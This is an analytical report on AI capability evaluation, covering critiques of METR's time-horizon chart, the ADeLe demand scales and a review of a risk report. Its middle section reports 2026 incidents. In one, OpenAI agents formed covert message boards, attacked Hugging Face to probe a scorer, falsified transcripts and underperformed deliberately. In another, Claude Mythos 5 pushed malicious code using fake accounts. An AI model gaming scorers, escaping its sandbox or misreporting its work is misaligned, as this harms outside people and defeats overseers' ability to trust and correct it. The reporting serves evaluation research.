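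Errors in the human times also matter. The March note estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Some tasks rank among the longest only because the people who tried them happened to be slow, so METR has probably overestimated the length of many of its longest tasks. Correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Even so, most of the alternative estimates stayed inside the published intervals, mainly because the intervals are so wide.

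*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that intervals this wide make the chart useless over short periods. METR's intervals for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, overlap substantially, although Claude Sonnet 3.5 was plainly more capable. METR partly answers this in its January note: models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so a comparison between two models is somewhat more precise than either model's estimate alone. But METR also says that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, which concedes most of the post's argument.

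In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in the subtitle of *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI, METR's time horizon chart, might soon be obsolete. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It added no later models to that version of the chart. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee doubted that colleagues could build software tasks hard enough to measure the best agents through the end of the year, and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

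Like the length of the tasks, the token budget can limit the measured time horizon. Testers set this budget to cap how much text the agent may read and write during an attempt. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task fails it, although it might have finished with more. In July the UK AI Security Institute reported that measured horizons grow as the budget grows. METR checks whether its budgets were sufficient, but a customer who pays for more tokens may still get a more capable agent than the one METR tested.

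### Whether every doubling is the same size

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as big as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. The time horizon offers a chance to test this claim, because researchers can estimate human time and difficulty for AI separately.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, analyzed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task is for AI mainly from which systems passed it, and partly from how long it takes humans. They then used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. METR's formula assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount.

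The line was nearly straight except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Improving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, and the step from 4 to 15 minutes may be very small. Any apparent leap in that part of the chart is due more to METR's tasks than to the models.

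Their version also predicted results better. They fitted each formula to part of the data and tested it on families of tasks they had held back, and theirs had the better average score on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the long horizons of 2026, the October analysis supports METR's approach more than it undermines it, because human time predicted difficulty well over the suite as a whole and the relationship was roughly linear above 30 minutes.

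Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also gives each system an ability score on an arbitrary scale, before any conversion into minutes or hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR may therefore have tracked general ability at software tasks quite accurately but converted it into the wrong number of minutes. This error would matter little for ranking models, but it would undermine the measure's appeal, which was that its unit had a concrete meaning.

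The March note and the October analysis also agree that predictions improve if every model is given the same slope β. Every model's 80% horizon is then the same fraction of its 50% horizon (a fifth if β is 0.6), so the 80% horizon adds no information to comparisons between models. METR's January note had already warned that the two figures are not independent estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real software work and that its human times are accurate, which are the assumptions most other critics have attacked. They also see no reason why the straight line should continue beyond 30 hours. It might flatten again or suddenly steepen for longer tasks, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect either change.

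### The new suite and the judgement tasks

METR published its replacement task suite on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite contains much longer tasks than the old one, and more open-ended tasks.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon of the leading models has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months, or a little over threefold growth in a year.

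A working week is about 40 hours, well short of the METR employee's guess of more than 100. The guess could still be right, because it was about the kind of software tasks in the old suite. Agents tend to do worse on messier tasks, so the same model may have a shorter horizon on a suite with more open-ended work.

METR estimated how long people would need for the new long tasks rather than timing them, presumably because timing four professionals on one 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled labour even if they all succeed. According to the March note, METR's estimates were less accurate than its timings, and one in five missed a task's true length by more than a factor of four. The "week" in the headline is therefore less reliable than the "two hours" that METR reported for GPT-5.

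METR also added tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

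METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet the same account says that METR considers newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. These statements are consistent only if METR's bar is lower than usefulness, or if the harsher verdicts cover a wider group of tasks or models.

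The judgement tasks matter because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a promising research direction, because the result may take months to appear and people may disagree about it. METR points out in its January note that tasks a computer can check are also the ones that suit an automatic benchmark. A developer can train a model on any task that METR can grade by program, so a suite of such tasks will tend to make models look more capable than they are.

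The size of the resulting gap is disputed. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calls extrapolations of METR's chart badly misleading about research work inside the laboratories. The new judgement tasks will not settle this quickly, because researchers get few data points when they have to read and score every design by hand, and "above the bar" cannot be converted into hours. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on work that is hard to check will remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, told MIT Technology Review that much more work is needed.

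### The trend and the single reading

METR's main defence, given in the January note, is that the important numbers from the chart were always the rate of growth and the forecast based on it, not the exact horizon of any model. For example, it makes no difference to the trend whether GPT-2 had a horizon of half a second or three seconds.

The doubling time is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizon estimates themselves. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has one of about 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings in 35 months, so the horizon doubled every 4.7 months on average. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is 6 hours, the doubling time becomes 5.4 months, and if it is 24 hours, 4.1 months. A fourfold difference in the model's estimated horizon therefore changes the doubling time by only about a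 third. If METR's timings were all too long by the same factor, the doubling time would not change.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this on METR's data nine days after the November update. METR ignores failed human attempts, though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Counting such attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's contractors were all faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual contractors differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

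The defence works less well against errors that grow with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who finish faster and make those tasks look shorter than they are. Outsiders cannot test this with the public data. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a similar worry. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent mistake in estimating their length could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

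The November figure is more exposed to this problem than the older trend because it depends on longer tasks and more estimates. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year. If METR had overestimated its longest tasks by a factor of two and timed the shorter ones correctly, one of those doublings would not be real, and the true doubling time would be about five months. That would still be faster than the seven months in the original paper. There is therefore strong evidence that growth on software tasks is rapid and exponential, but not that the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months from 4.3, METR's January estimate for the period since 2023.

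Even a well-measured trend can produce a poor forecast. The original paper extended its seven-month doubling time and projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it in a little over seven months, during 2027. Forecasts that allow the doubling time to shrink are even more sensitive to their assumptions. According to the January note, changing one parameter for this effect in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for setting that parameter.

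## Two incidents of 2026 in which the evaluation itself failed

Benchmark scores and time horizons rest on the assumption that an agent works on its task and stays inside the test. In July 2026 that assumption proved false in two cybersecurity evaluations. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In the other, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The testers were measuring how well the models could hack, and their scoring rules did not cover what the agents did outside the task.

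### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof that it got in. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

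For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the events. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to use a shared internal service as a message board. By 13 July these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

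Faulty tasks contributed to the incident. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given these tasks could only fail or cheat, and many looked for a way to cheat.

According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, the agents took about four hours to find a method for producing the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted these flags. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would go through their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up that check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, hoping to find records there that would show how the scorer worked.

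To learn why agents joined, the investigators had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 were interested in both. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. Still, the result suggests a different main motive from the one reported in July, when The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's account as describing an attempt to steal solutions. If test designers only hide their answer keys, they won't address agents' interest in the scorer, which was the more common motive.

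### What happened to the scores

A score is supposed to describe what an agent achieves with the tools and permissions of the test. OpenAI's agents also had a shared internal service, routes to the open internet, stolen credentials and one another, so the system in operation extended well beyond the test's sandbox.

An agent could therefore pass with a flag it had never earned. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to learn something about the scorer for the others, so a failure could be deliberate. One wrote that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was rational. A tester who saw only the result would have attributed that failure to a lack of skill.

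Sharing also undermines the statistics, since testers who average over many attempts usually treat the attempts as independent. Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of discovering a cheat. If they work separately, cheating adds about 0.1 percentage points to the expected score. The chance that at least one agent finds the cheat is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If any agent that finds it posts it for the rest, all of them can pass, so the expected score from cheating rises to about 63% although no single agent has become more capable.

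Wijk and colleagues think the group also reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. A capability evaluation of a single agent, however well designed, would have missed this.

Checking the outcome, as Anthropic's guide recommends, would not have helped here, because the agents could produce the correct outcome by cheating. Testers could not fully rely on the transcripts either, because agents had falsified the record of a command or its result in at least 96 of about 1,300. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

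Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. A pass-or-fail score does not distinguish the agent that refused from the others that failed, although the difference would matter a great deal to a company choosing which model to deploy.

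OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. That point is fair but addresses only part of the problem, because the attack happened before any decision about release could have prevented it. About 5% of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had turned off its cyber safeguards for the test. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

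Some commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had set the dates and the seven questions, and could redact what the investigators published. One argued that such a report should not be called independent. Wijk and colleagues disclose most of these limits themselves. They also say they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models involved. Its readings often reflected the agents' viewpoint, so the counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives.

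The investigators also had no access to the prototype, so they could not rerun it with one condition changed to see what had led agents to join. UK AISI was able to do this with Mythos 5.

### The UK test and its replays

UK AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. To find out what models can do, UK AISI tests them with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the instructions did not specify what the agents must not do online.

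Between 25 and 28 July, agents made 122 attempts at two challenges. The institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical report, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for a couple, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

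The conditions were permissive because a tester who blocks the internet and leaves the safeguards on may underestimate what a model could do for a criminal who has removed the safeguards. But the same conditions let the agent reach people who have nothing to do with the test. This makes it hard to measure the full extent of a dangerous ability safely, and it gets harder as the ability grows.

For the replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the evaluation and ran Mythos 5 in them. They studied the model's reasoning and asked it directly about the scope of the task. As in July, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

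When the institute told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for what the model did. It could give the right answer about the harm, but that answer had little influence on its actions.

A model like Mythos 5 could therefore behave badly as an agent while doing well on safety tests made up of questions, such as most of those that Prandi and colleagues examined. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

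Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat conduct like the attacks in the replays as important evidence of an alignment failure. (Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set.) One objection is that Mythos 5 was right that the people in the replays were simulated, even if its reasons were bad, so the attacks show little about how it would treat real people. But the July incident supports the recommendation, because the model reasoned in the same way then and the people were real.

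Anthropic called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Settling this would require a test that the newer models do not recognise as one.

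### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested, so its test results will look safer than its conduct in use. Mythos 5 shows a different danger, which is that a model may stop trying to avoid harm because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that its surroundings aren't real.

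Sometimes the testers cause the mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude had much better grounds for its belief in those cases than Mythos 5 did in the UK test.

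In December, UK AISI reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests a model's conduct instead of its ability. This does not mean that the model was sure, or that it changed its behaviour in all of those cases. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the same thought comes up in ordinary use. If the rate there were also 96%, the model would be unable to tell tests from real work and its conduct in tests might be typical after all, whereas a rate of 1% would mean that it was very good at spotting tests.

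Even so, a 96% rate leaves testers with few runs that show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. Only 40 out of 1,000 runs would contain no sign of suspicion. If the model did something harmful in 1% of such runs, testers would have a 67% chance of never seeing it in those 40. They would need 25,000 runs to collect 1,000 without any sign of suspicion, and even in those the model might have suspected a test without writing it down.

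### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the danger from its models is acceptably low. The 186-page August 2026 edition covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. One is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to important systems acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic rated that risk low as of July.

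METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March and a section on automated research in May. On 20 October it published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

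After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded. The published report had already given some cause for doubt because it included an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which the blogger thezvi discusses in a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

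The reasoning is easier to follow with a simple formula. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it has to be able to, it has to try, and the safeguards have to fail:

risk = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

If there is a 1% chance that the model is able, the risk cannot exceed 1%, even if the model would certainly try and the safeguards would certainly fail. METR could therefore agree with Anthropic's rating while seriously doubting its evidence on the other two factors. But if a later model has a 50% chance of being able, the same doubts mean the risk could be as high as 50%. To get back to 1%, Anthropic would need good evidence that there is at most a 2% chance that such a model would try and the safeguards would fail.

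The argument depends on capability evaluations because they supply most of the evidence about what a model cannot do. That evidence consists of failures, which are a weaker basis for prediction than passes. Evaluators also need tasks that models still fail, and METR's own suite was running out of them in the spring. The Hugging Face attack adds another difficulty, since a group of agents may be able to do something that each agent fails to do alone.

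The conclusion also goes out of date quickly. In the roughly three months between mid-July and METR's review, time horizons grew by almost 80% if they double every 3.6 months, or by about 50% if they double every five months. A longer horizon on software tasks does not by itself make a catastrophe possible, but evidence that a model lacks some ability needs renewing about as often as companies release new models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators who are short of time and computing power.

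METR's argument was still reasonable. Limited capability was the strongest reason for reassurance that METR could find, and outsiders can check it more easily than a model's intentions. Epoch AI has also pointed out that cybersecurity benchmarks had indicated before July that the models could carry out serious attacks. The benchmarks had not indicated that the models would attack people outside the test.

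### Would an autonomy label have predicted either incident?

A label for unaided capability would have given much the same warning as the benchmarks. The two tests differed greatly, however, in how much autonomy they granted. OpenAI's agents had narrow permissions. They were not allowed to contact each other and had one permitted way into each target. A label describing these permissions would have been falsely reassuring, because the agents had found ways around them.

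Mythos 5, by contrast, had open internet access and no user to consult. Any scheme that grades agents by how much they involve a user would have rated it at or near the highest level of autonomy. That rating would have been correct, and it might have led UK AISI to ask what safeguards separated the model from the public. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. But the same rating would have applied to all 43 runs, including the 34 in which Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action. Even with full knowledge of the set-up, the institute had not anticipated conduct this severe.

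Such a label would also apply to many harmless runs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources, and found the four incidents it already knew of and no others as serious. Most of those runs presumably had no user to consult either. Because the label would apply to nearly all automated testing, a laboratory could not use it to decide which test to stop.

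Labeling each agent separately, for example with the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, would not have helped either. The attack on Hugging Face came from a group of agents that formed during the test, so nobody could have assessed it beforehand.

The best predictor would have been a record of exercised autonomy, meaning what these models had already done when left alone. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the shared internal service. Heavy use by agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then investigated, paused some evaluations and replaced the service with a fresh copy. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving one another messages again.

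Anyone who had connected those events would have had more reason for concern than any score or label could give. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including how an agent's training and working conditions produced its motives. A log would not have been enough for the UK test unless Mythos 5 had done something similar before, but OpenAI had about two months of warnings to record.

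## Rating what tasks demand: the ADeLe scales

Some researchers want to repair capability evaluation instead of replacing it. They argue that a percentage score predicts little because it averages over whatever questions a benchmark contains. The most developed repair is ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rate each question by the abilities it demands, estimate how much of each ability a model has, and compare the two to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly.

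The 2025 preprint covers 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. *Nature* published the work in 2026, as the ADeLe Team notes in a post urging other researchers to adopt the method.

### Eighteen kinds of demand

Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality and volume. Atypicality rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, to allow for contamination. Volume rises with the time a competent person would need to answer. Ten easy sums in one question are harder to get right than one, although they take no more skill at arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard each answer is to guess.

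Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study. The same question can rate high on one scale and low on another. For example, if Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, the question of where Sally will look for it may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

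OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned all 289,944 ratings, using a written rubric for each scale with three sample questions per level. It did not see how any model had answered. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people per question, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 for applied science. The human raters' agreement with one another before they met was 0.83. This shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as the team does, though outside raters would have provided stronger evidence.

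### From ratings to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on a scale using only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would stay the same. Testing more models would not change its ability either, though it can shift every score on a merged index such as Epoch's.

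An invented example shows what the profile adds. A small reasoning model has an ability of 5 in logical reasoning and 3 in applied science, and a large older model has the reverse. One task consists of logic puzzles that demand reasoning at level 4 and hardly any knowledge. The other consists of medical questions that demand applied science at level 4 and hardly any reasoning. Suppose that success depends only on the main demand, with a slope of 1.5 per level:

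p = σ(1.5 × (ability − demand))

| | Logic puzzles | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model | 82% | 18% |
| Large older model | 18% | 82% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 50% |

The two tasks have the same average score, so someone who knew only that would expect the small model to do equally well on both. Real models differ in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training it to reason step by step improves its logic and mathematics.

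*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes a flaw in how ADeLe calculates abilities. If a question demands formal science at level 4 and natural science at level 3, a model with abilities of 6 and 1 respectively will probably fail because it knows too little natural science. The method counts that failure against the model's formal science ability and leaves the question out when calculating its natural science ability. The profiles are therefore least accurate for models with very uneven abilities, even though profiles are most useful for those models.

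Zhou and colleagues also treat the levels as true quantities, so that level 6 is twice the demand of level 3. They base this on a rule of thumb that only a tenth as many people could answer at each higher level. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to support this better with results from school and intelligence tests. They had language models extrapolate from the test-takers to the world's population, which the Policy Lab considered too fragile to rely on. Lewis's doubt about whether any capability scale has equal steps therefore applies to ADeLe too.

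### How well the ratings predict success

To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest for each model instead of relying on a single curve. A random forest is a program that combines many simple decision trees. The only inputs to these forests are a question's 18 ratings and its guessability. The researchers compare them with a random forest that uses a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a language model fine-tuned on the full text of the questions.

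The scores below give the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
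| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings predicted results as well as the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. Training with the ratings took four seconds per model, while the fine-tuned model needed 300 hours on a specialised chip. On unseen benchmarks, the success rates predicted from the ratings were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the alternatives.

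The ratings' advantage was smallest for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that was the strongest of the 15 and the kind that matters most now. On unseen benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.71 for o1 and the fine-tuned model 0.70, compared with 0.83 and 0.74 for GPT-4o, although the ratings still gave much better probabilities for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail. They also report that six of the scales predict about as well as the full set, so using all 18 has to be justified by what they explain.

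Even the unseen benchmarks were fairly similar to the rest. Zhou and colleagues kept only text questions with an objectively right answer that a program could check, and excluded tasks that call for long answers or have several valid ones. Their results are good evidence that the ratings carry over from one exam-style benchmark to another, but the study did not test open-ended work.

Since the preprint, models have become too capable for the question set. The Policy Lab examined 21 models and found that at least one had passed level 5 on every dimension. ADeLe has no questions above level 5, so the best models' scores depend on how often they make mistakes on questions well below their limit. METR had the same problem when it ran out of long tasks. The scales have no upper limit, as Zhou and colleagues say, but someone still has to write harder questions. They propose a second rubric for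 levels 5 to 10.

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its makers say it does. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities the makers claim to measure with those the benchmarks do measure. The best match was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine benchmarks scored 0%, including one drawn from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. By the preprint's criterion, a benchmark measures an ability only if its questions cover a wide range of difficulty, so a score of 0% does not mean that the LSAT requires no reasoning.

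### The theory behind a score

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators should state a theory of capability before interpreting a score, and ADeLe does much of what they call for. Even a simple average assumes a theory, in which every question is equally informative and every error is random noise around the model's true ability. Other theories, mostly from educational testing, can lead to different conclusions from the same answers.

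Suppose a question involves two skills and a model has mastered only one. On one theory the model needs both skills, and on another either is enough. Suppose also that a model with the required skills still answers wrongly 10% of the time, and a model without them guesses correctly 20% of the time. The predicted success rate is then 20% on the first theory and 90% on the second.

ADeLe's ratings don't settle this choice. The Policy Lab gives the example of asking a model to calculate the distance between two obscure villages from several documents. A model that has memorized the distance can answer without the careful reading and geometry that the task seems to demand.

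Jo and Wilson also object that AI errors are not random. Rewording a question or changing a setting can shift a model's performance systematically, yet a benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question. They ask evaluators to state and justify the assumptions behind a result in an "Evaluation Card", but they don't recommend a single theory for every test.

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that every benchmark is based on a theory of the capability it measures, whether or not its makers state one, and that this theory changes the field. Developers build systems that do well on the benchmark, and researchers gradually come to understand the capability as whatever the benchmark rewards, which leaves them no way to notice what the benchmark left out.

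The paper's main example is a proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for "autonomous learning", in which a system would learn from the world without people running its training. (This differs from an agent working without its user.) They suggest comparing how many attempts the system and a person need to learn a new task. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on this because of its earlier training, without learning in the way they describe. A better test would interrupt the feedback the system gets from its surroundings and check whether its learning suffers. Kalaitzidis considers a test valid only if a system without the mechanism being tested for would fail it.

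That standard is reasonable for a claim about how a system learns, but too strict for many practical purposes. A hospital that wants to know whether a model will read a chart correctly doesn't need to know the mechanism, provided the prediction holds for its own patients. Kalaitzidis accepts that the framework should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in truly new conditions equally well, but reports no experiment. ADeLe infers ability from right answers alone, so it would fail the mechanism test. Its success on unseen benchmarks is some evidence that the test is unnecessary, but those benchmarks were too similar to the others for the evidence to be conclusive.

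### Whether any scale covers autonomy

None of the 18 scales covers acting without instructions, asking for help or stopping. The closest measures the ability to recognise the limits of one's own knowledge. An agent needs that ability to know when to ask, but it can have it and still continue without asking. In UK AISI's replays, Mythos 5 could identify that an attack would harm real people and often attacked anyway. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their question set contains little that tests agents, and the models had no tools.

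Adding an autonomy scale of the same kind would probably produce another capability score. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) sorts tasks by complexity and defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex level it can complete from start to finish at a set success rate, which is a measure of unaided capability. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) comes closer to measuring granted autonomy. It rates jobs by how much of the work an agent could take over, from nothing to the whole task, and separately records obstacles such as a law that requires a person to sign. But that rating describes the job, so it would be the same for a cautious agent and a reckless one.

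Members of the ADeLe group have started to measure tendencies as well, which they call propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more of an ability is never worse, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. They therefore give each task a band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

p = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

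Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and a sets how sharply success falls off outside the band. The value of A makes p reach 1 in the middle of the band, and p is about 50% at either limit.

This approach suits autonomy well. A scale could run from −3, for an agent that asks about everything, to +3, for one that never asks. The acceptable band might be 0 to +3 for correcting spelling in a draft, and −3 to −1 for deleting old customer records. An agent at +1 would suit the first job but be dangerous in the second, even if it had the skill for both.

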